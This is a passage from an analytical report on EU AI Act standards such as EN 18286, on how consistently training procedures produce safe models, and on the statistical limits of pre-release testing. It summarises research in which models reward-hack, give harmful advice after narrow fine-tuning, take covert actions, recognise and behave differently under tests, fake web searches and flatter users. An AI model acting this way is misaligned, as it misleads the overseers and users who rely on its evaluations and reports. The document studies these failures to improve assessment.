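The European Union has made the strongest official demand for standards that deal more directly with the product. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

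Citation gives the standard its legal effect. A system that complies with a cited standard is presumed to conform with the law, and the European Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise. The Commission's revised standardisation request limits this presumption to the legal requirements that the standard, or the cited part of it, covers. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal provisions.

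In October 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, published a policy brief on what these standards should look like, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The brief objects that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. For example, the triage assistant's maker might rationally rank a missed heart attack, which could bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, below a data leak, but for the patient the missed heart attack is far worse. The brief therefore asks for standards centred on systems and products, covering the whole life cycle, including monitoring and updates after release. It adds that documents containing only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity.

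The JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to set criteria for choosing both, and to require providers to show that their choices are appropriate and effective. It treats robustness in a similar way. For cybersecurity, standards would define objectives and how to test whether they are met.

A standard can be centred on the product, in the JRC's sense, without containing any numbers. Such a standard would still give an assessor more to check than a pure management standard does, because the triage assistant's maker would have to choose a measure, such as the share of emergencies missed, set a limit, justify it and test the assistant against it. The maker would be writing its own behaviour requirement, and the value of that requirement would depend largely on whether an assessor could reject the limit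 as too lenient.

The brief does not necessarily reflect the European Commission's official position. The Commission itself says that ISO/IEC 42001 helps to set up an AI management system, but that the standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission has therefore requested a separate European standard.

The Commission objects to the aim of ISO/IEC 42001, not to procedure standards in general. The replacement it requested also regulates management, because the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The JRC suggests that the new standard could reuse some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

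### General methods with sector limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General ("horizontal") standards would define testing methods, risk management duties and the form that evidence must take. Sector profiles would add the limits for a particular use. A clinical triage profile, for instance, could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of harmless cases it recognises as harmless). It could also require the system's confidence estimates to be equally trustworthy across specified demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same family of tests with different limits.

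Their proposal also deals with variation between runs, by requiring stable measurements instead of identical outputs. A laboratory would first fix the seeds and software versions to get a baseline, then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real service and report how much the results differed between runs and between machines. A language model has no realistic chance of meeting the requirement "The assistant shall always give the same reply", but an assessor can check "Measured sensitivity shall stay above the limit across 20 runs on two kinds of server", so that requirement would satisfy Clause 5.5.

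Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require staged release where nobody knows the right limit yet. The provider would release the system to a small group of users, watch for early signs of harm and expand access gradually. The provider would also have to decide in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation, since repeating the full evaluation after every update could cost too much.

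This is a convincing answer to the problem of variety, because it explains how a standard with no thresholds can be useful without being sufficient. But it depends on somebody writing the sector profiles. Until a clinical profile exists, the triage assistant's maker has a method for measuring missed emergencies but no outside limit to compare the result with. Bisconti and Galisai also warn of a gap between authorities, where the health and digital regulators each assume the other is responsible for a control.

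### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

Even with a perfect test, someone would have to decide where to set the limit. An AI assistant that sends more people to the emergency department will usually miss fewer heart attacks, but it will also send more people who only have indigestion. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they have no special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed heart attack, because that depends on what a society values and what its hospitals can afford.

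One can object on these grounds that a standards committee shouldn't set such limits at all. Its members are experts who take part through national standards bodies, and voters can't remove them. The Commission's request calls for measures to help small companies and societal groups take part, but complaints about openness persist. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

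The objection is valid but limited, and it gives committees a respectable reason to leave thresholds out. But if neither the standard nor the law sets a limit, the provider chooses one, and it has a commercial interest in a limit that its product already meets. Leaving the choice to the provider is harder to defend than giving it to a committee that represents many interests.

A public authority could set the limit and leave the test method to the standard. Food law works roughly like this, as with the pesticide limits for rice. Under the AI Act, "common specifications" could serve this purpose. The Commission adopts them by a legal act, and providers can follow them instead of a harmonised standard. A health ministry could also write a limit into its purchasing contracts without waiting for a committee.

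### The European standards in December 2026

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has produced one standard that the Commission has cited for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm briefing, described it in December as the first harmonised standard to support the Act. Complying with the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management.

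EN 18286 is a procedure standard, as its title and scope make clear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", and it does give providers a clearer legal route.

The catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), includes the opening clauses of the draft released for comment in October 2025. These clauses differ from ISO/IEC 42001 in ways the JRC would welcome. The draft defines "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must determine which AI systems its quality management system covers, so a certificate holder would find it harder to omit the triage assistant unnoticed. Later clauses address verification, changes to systems, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

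The opening clauses define a quality objective as a measurable goal, and a note adds that the provider sets it. They set no limit on how any system behaves. The provider may use cited standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions to meet the Act's essential requirements, including accuracy and robustness. In the draft's example, a maker of AI fall detectors develops a solution internally, based on a detailed risk assessment from which it derives its specific requirements. CEN could have changed the text before publication, but a standard written for every sector is unlikely to set a numerical threshold.

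The standards more likely to affect behaviour directly were further behind. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 in July, it said the wider set of standards would support risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Slovenian editions of two drafts, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, are dated 1 July 2026. A logging standard can make failures easier to find, but it doesn't limit how often they happen. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that document will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

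If the accuracy and robustness standards follow the JRC's brief, they will specify how providers should choose and justify thresholds, but let providers set most of the values themselves. The JRC does expect more specific requirements for some types of system, such as those that process language or images.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its recitals cite the late arrival of harmonised standards as one of the reasons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates don't depend on when the standards appear. If the accuracy standard hasn't appeared by the date that applies to a provider, the provider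 will have to choose its own measure and limit, and defend both without a presumption of conformity.

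## Does the same training procedure produce the same behaviour?

EN 18286 and other procedure standards support a conclusion about behaviour only if the procedure reliably produces the wanted property (premise 2). Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2020 by running one training procedure several times and comparing the resulting models. Models that perform similarly on the usual tests often behave differently in other conditions.

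### What a procedure leaves open

Call the training procedure R. However detailed R is, it leaves some choices to the developer. The developer picks a random seed, which typically determines the model's starting values, the order of the training examples, or both. The developer also picks any data that R doesn't list, and settings such as the learning rate (how strongly each batch of examples changes the model) and the point at which training stops. Call these choices c and the resulting model M(R, c). Let B(M, E) be the rate at which model M does something unwanted under conditions E, such as the share of emergencies the triage assistant misses when patients write in their own words.

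Suppose a hospital wants that rate to stay at or below a limit L. Conformity to R assures this only if the following statement is true:

> B(M(R, c), E) ≤ L for every choice c that R permits and every condition E within the scope.

A single permitted choice that leads to a model above the limit, under a single condition in scope, makes the statement false.

Defenders of a procedure can make weaker claims. One is that at least 95 per cent of the permitted choices lead to a model within the limit. This has a clear meaning for random seeds, because a developer can draw seeds at random and count the failures. It is much less clear for data and settings, because developers choose those for reasons such as cost, and nobody knows how often each combination will occur. Another claim is that models trained under R miss fewer emergencies on average than models trained without it. That could be a good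 reason for a regulator to require R, but the hospital buys one model and can't work out how that model behaves from the average of all the models R might have produced.

### Underspecification

The best-known early evidence comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Developers usually check a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on that check. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds, confirmed that they matched on held-out data, and then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary check doesn't cover.

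In one experiment, 50 trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

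The team also trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are, which gave 100 models. All of them were about equally accurate, with scores that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then had each model compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking", and measured how closely its associations between jobs and gender correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. It was only weakly related to accuracy, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have had little control over how strongly it associated jobs with gender.

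If the training data are misleading, every model trained on them tends to share the same defect, and an assessor can find it by testing any one of them. Underspecification is harder to detect because the defect varies from model to model. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one checkpoint (a saved version of a model), not the method that produced it. A developer therefore can't use one model's good result as proof that the next model trained by the same procedure will do as well.

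The size of the problem depends on the behaviour. When the 50 image classifiers were tested on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation of their scores was just 0.2 points, twice the ordinary figure. A stress test reveals large differences between models only if it involves something that the training left open.

### Repeated runs of language models

Developers today usually fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, rather than train one from scratch. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose datasets, using five random seeds for each combination, and then sent each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled in every case, even though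 the data contained no safety-related questions, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Some of that gap may come from chance in how the models generate text, since scores also varied when the team tested a single model repeatedly.

Some properties are much more stable than others within the same set of runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs, identical except for the seed, intended to make a model reason in Greek. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. Their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than the largest effect of any deliberate change in the study (6.3 points). The share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. If the triage assistant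 varied like that, every version might discuss symptoms in the right language, but some might often leave out the line with the recommended action.

Run-to-run variation also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy over five seeds was about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). A committee therefore can't measure the variation on one task and assume that the figure applies to others.

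Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a program rewards the good ones, adds another source of chance because the model trains on its own random attempts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when coding models begin reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the automatic check to earn the reward without solving the problem. The team collected 325 training runs under 33 recipes and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Repeated runs of the same recipe reached that point at different steps, so the paper treats the onset as a probability distribution for each recipe. Even five runs predicted the onset poorly, with a median that differed from that of five further runs of the same recipe by about 24 per cent on average. A standard that required developers to stop training at a fixed step would therefore stop some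 runs too late and others earlier than necessary.

A committee that sees only one training run of each procedure could also easily recommend the wrong one by chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes using three seeds each, and the results varied more between seeds than between schemes. Under one scheme, an effect on the model's behaviour was positive for two seeds and negative for the third.

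The most systematic study is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which separates the effects of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, from those of the safety training that follows. The team did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and safety-trained each resulting model twice, with different random seeds, to produce 150 models. They then measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past each model's safeguards. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses (a correlation of 0.984). The correlation dropped to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

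The pretraining data mattered more for how often safeguards failed overall, accounting for 49 per cent of the variance between models. The particular pretraining run accounted for 32 per cent and the safety-training seed for 19 per cent. These shares are rough, and the plausible range for the data is 12 to 70 per cent. If they are about right, a standard that controlled the pretraining data perfectly would still leave about half of the variation in these models uncontrolled. The largest models had a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial systems, and nobody has repeated the experiment at commercial scale.

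According to the same study, products built from the same base model with the same safety training may well have very similar weaknesses. That could make a standard more dependable, but it also means an attack on one product would probably work on the others.

### Emergent misalignment

The choices in c include data that nobody thought relevant to safety. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour on unrelated ones. A model that the team fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect.

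How often this happened depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions it chose afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions it fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was. Later experiments with other data have produced high rates on broader sets of questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent after narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports data, measured on 168 prompts from outside those fields.

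The effect is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three others with only one. A developer who trained one of those three once and tested the result could have concluded that the data were harmless or dangerous, depending on the seed.

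Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Some models with almost the same overall rate had quite different mixtures of these behaviours. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so it can't say how much of the difference came from the data rather than chance.

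Even the length of the answers in the training data can affect a model's behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to correct the misalignment with about 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the rapid correction largely disappeared. A standard that required developers to "correct unsafe behaviour with reviewed examples of safe advice" would have permitted both versions of the training.

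### What a procedure can still achieve

Procedures are still useful because they can change how often a behaviour occurs, even if they can't guarantee how a particular model will behave. OpenAI and Apollo Research have reported that training against covert behaviour greatly lowered its measured rate. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as the misaligned models, but with good answers, and the control models showed almost none of the misalignment. Good data clearly help, and a standard can require them.

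Training recipes can also differ reliably in their typical behaviour, even when single runs vary too much to show it. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that ranked unseen recipes by their typical onset of reward hacking, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. They used the simulator to find better orderings of the same training problems, and models trained for about 97 per cent longer before hacking took over. A standard could reasonably recommend these orderings without guaranteeing that any single run would be free of hacking.

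Tighter instructions can narrow the distribution further. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that the models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. The other two runs kept 75 and 87 per cent. However, the right moment to stop varied. One large model was still safe at step 24 with one seed, but its last safe checkpoint with the other seed was at step 12. The instructions therefore need to require testing each model's checkpoints as it trains and stopping before misalignment appears.

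Adjusting the training settings doesn't always help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to get better results from one narrow dataset by varying the learning schedule. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better aligned and had learned the training task equally well. The problem in that case seems to lie mostly in the data, and specifying the schedule in more detail would not have solved it.

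### Ten developers and one procedure

Suppose ten developers each build a triage assistant under the invented standard on safety training. The committee has since added a test in which an assistant may miss at most 2 per cent of 1,000 scripted emergencies. All ten plan the training, check their data, record every run and pass the test. Ten hospitals then use the assistants for a year and count the emergencies each assistant misses.

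| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in the test (%) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Missed in use (%) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9.2 |

The test results are too close to rank, because with 1,000 conversations and a true miss rate of about 1 per cent, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. In use, however, J's assistant misses more than eight times as many emergencies as A's.

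Developer J bought its example conversations from a supplier whose writers described symptoms in complete sentences, as the scripted test does. Its assistant does badly when a patient types "chest tight cant breathe". The standard required J to check the examples for medical errors, and there were none. Developers C and I used the same base model, data and settings, and differed only in their random seeds. Both assistants handle scripted emergencies well, but Developer I's assistant often overlooks a symptom that the patient mentions late in the conversation, which doesn't happen in any of the test's scripts.

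Suppose also that similar assistants missed 8 per cent of emergencies before the standard existed. The ten new ones average 3.1 per cent, so the standard may have prevented many deaths, and a health ministry would have good reason to keep it. But if a hospital can tolerate no more than 4 per cent, two of the ten conforming assistants are unacceptable, and one of them, J's, is worse than the old average. The developers' certificates and test reports would not help the hospital avoid those two.

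### What a standard would have to fix or measure

A standard could try to make premise 2 true by specifying the base model, the data, the settings and the rule for stopping. Chang and colleagues found that specifying the seed as well still isn't enough. They repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and the weaknesses of the three models correlated at only 0.844 on average. That is much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for models that share one run. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations can accumulate over a long training run. To get the same behaviour, developers would have to start from the same finished model. A standard that required this would be close to prescribing a product, and would prevent developers from improving on that model.

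A committee could instead leave the choices open and measure how much they matter. The developer, or a laboratory, would train several models under the procedure, vary the seeds and the permitted data, and report the spread of results. This would take many runs. If ten independently trained models all stay within the limit, one can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 26 per cent of such models would exceed it (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Lowering that figure to 5 per cent takes 59 models without a failure. Repeating a light fine-tuning run 59 times may be practical, but repeating pretraining that often is not, at least for large models. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a model with 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 hours of processor time, so 59 runs would take 885,000 hours.

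Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require confidence intervals for safety-related measurements and records of the data, settings and tuning methods behind each model. Both would help, but a confidence interval from repeated tests of one model doesn't show how much the results would vary if the developer trained it again. A standard meant to provide evidence about the training procedure has to require developers to report that variation separately from the uncertainty about a single model.

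For most buyers, a test of every trained model would be more useful and much cheaper. The standard would require each model a developer intends to release, including retrained versions, to meet stated limits under stated conditions. Premise 2 would then matter much less, and the procedure would serve mainly to make failures rarer and easier to trace. In the invented example, testing with 1,000 more conversations in patients' own words, where symptoms sometimes come up late, would very probably have caught both I and J.

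The standard would also have to deal with repeated attempts. If one model in ten passes a test by luck, a developer that trains 20 models has about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.9²⁰). Retraining after a failure is sensible, and banning it would only discourage improvement. But the developer should have to report how many models it trained, and the laboratory should test the chosen model on conversations that were not used to choose it.

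## How much does a standard evaluation say about behaviour in use?

A laboratory that tests every model before release can still mislead the hospital if the test doesn't resemble real use (premise 4). Even a perfectly realistic test covers far fewer conversations than the triage assistant will handle, so a clean result is limited evidence of how the assistant will behave in use.

### The rule of three

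Suppose that the assistant gives a dangerous reply in a fraction p of conversations, and that a laboratory runs n independent test conversations from the same mix as the real ones. The probability that none of them contains a dangerous reply is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
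>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If a test of 10,000 conversations finds no dangerous replies, it puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on their rate. At 200,000 conversations a day, that allows up to about 60 dangerous replies a day. To show that there is fewer than one a day, the laboratory would need about 600,000 clean conversations. If it found one dangerous reply, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the laboratory would need about 950,000 conversations in total, with no second dangerous reply. The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases.

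Drug regulators use the same rule. The drug-safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect may exist even if no trial patient had it, and that the rule also applies to subgroups such as age groups. If only 300 of the laboratory's 10,000 conversations concern small children, the bound for those conversations is 1 in 100.

The trials also have to be independent. A laboratory that runs each of 100 scripts 100 times has 10,000 results and learns a great deal about those scripts. But the assistant could still handle about 3 per cent of real situations badly, because the laboratory sampled only 100 situations.

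### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers ran into this limit long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will keep running. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, they calculated the probability that it survives another t hours as

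> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of failing before it doubles its record of failure-free hours. If we count conversations instead of hours, an assistant with 10,000 clean test conversations has an even chance of giving a dangerous reply within the next 10,000. At 200,000 conversations a day, those arrive in 72 minutes, and the assistant's chance of getting through a whole day without a dangerous reply is about 5 per cent (10,000/210,000).

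Someone with good reasons to expect a safe assistant can be more optimistic, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons, not the test. One reason might be a trusted development method. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects. An observer who starts with no opinion of the method should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this figure was probably optimistic, because the formula treats the projects as alike. Combining a good record with a clean test raises confidence further, but not dramatically. A maker's history of following a procedure standard is therefore relevant evidence, but it can't replace the hundreds of thousands of trials that weren't run.

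In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

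A chat assistant is an easier case, because one dangerous reply in 200,000 is a much less demanding target than one failure in a billion, and a laboratory can run thousands of conversations at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can avoid the limit when a system receives few inputs and they can test it much faster than it runs in service. But they point out that someone has to decide whether each output is correct. If a clinician needs two minutes per conversation, grading 600,000 conversations takes 20,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work.

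The laboratory could use another language model as the grader, but it would have to allow for the grader's mistakes. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of dangerous replies and finds none in 10,000 conversations, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000, or from 60 to 75 dangerous replies a day.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A single pass-or-fail trial will rarely distinguish a query that draws a dangerous reply once in 500 attempts from one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst queries will be in a much larger set.

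The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood. The team converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n reaches. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line:

> log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

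The team estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to larger values of n. This way, a test of 1,000 queries can give a forecast for the worst query in 100,000, even if the model hasn't yet given a harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues used small tests to forecast how Anthropic's Claude models would respond to much larger numbers of requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling many replies. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast how likely the worst query in 90,000 was to produce a harmful answer, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared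 with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a hospital, but a developer can still use the forecasts to see that failures are about to appear after a test that found none. A count of zero failures can't show this. The forecasts also help with risks that are small for each message but add up over many. If each of 200,000 messages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 86 per cent.

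The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The team didn't study cases where they differ, and acknowledges that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. The largest query sets in the experiments were also at most a thousand times the size of the test, while the biggest services handle billions of queries. For the triage assistant, a forecast based on tidy scripts would mainly describe how often it fails on scripts of that kind.

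### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Carmakers designed some diesel engines to detect emissions tests and run differently during them, but a language model can develop this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that training made OpenAI's models take fewer covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user. They cautioned that they couldn't rule out that part of the drop came from the models' awareness of being tested. A model's score would improve whether it had become more honest or better at recognising tests.

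Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but when researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested, the rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8 per cent. The original result of zero was clearly unreliable, though 8 per cent isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use, because tampering with a model's internals may have other effects too.

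Many tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed complete conversations to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The model classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the conversations from six groups of evaluations as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of the conversations from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

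A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so OpenAI also looked for signs of awareness in the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote as it worked. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, 26.8 per cent of cases included a mention that its alignment was being tested. The figure was 0.018 per cent in real conversations and zero in tests of coding and mathematics. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to be a serious problem for tests of honesty and a smaller one for tests of skill. A model would probably recognise a scripted triage test as a test, but there is no direct evidence that this would change its medical advice.

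### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose building the test from real traffic. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for unwanted behaviour. They use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and OpenAI can check the forecast later by running the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

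GPT-5.2 judged 5.1 per cent of these simulated conversations to be tests, and 5.4 per cent of real ones. The team compared forecast and actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour over three releases. The whole study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

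The method did less well against a simple baseline that predicts no change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and the team's pre-specified statistical test found no overall advantage. It did better in the categories where rates had changed substantially, which is where developers most need a forecast, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories.

Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. If the triage assistant's maker underestimated by the same factor, a forecast of one dangerous reply a day would mean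 about 21 a day in use.

The rule of three still applies to replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. Their main study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about either. A maker launching its first assistant has no earlier conversations to replay. Independent laboratories usually can't get private conversations, but the team found that they could use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. A standard could realistically require laboratories to run the less accurate WildChat version.

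### When the test itself is wrong

Even a realistic test can mislead if it marks answers incorrectly. Developers widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, to measure how well models write software, until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that they stop. OpenAI had audited the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, or at least 16 per cent of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, so nobody can simply adjust the published scores to correct for both.

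OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but reported in July that it was faulty too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The company uses such scores in its safety decisions and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. For example, if a test understates a model's dangerous skills, a company might release the model with too few safeguards.

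The February audit concentrated on tasks that models failed, which is a sensible way to find checks that are too strict but a poor way to find ones that are too lenient. Lenient checks matter more for the triage assistant because they would let a dangerous reply pass, so a laboratory should also have clinicians review a random sample of the passes. If a standard printed a fixed set of test questions, errors in them would also be slow to correct, since amending a standard takes much longer than the five months in which OpenAI changed its mind about SWE-bench Pro.

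### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI carried out all its usual checks on an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but withdrew the update within days of releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal in training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI put it through four kinds of check:

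- Tests on fixed datasets, covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally gave good results.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, as well as answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
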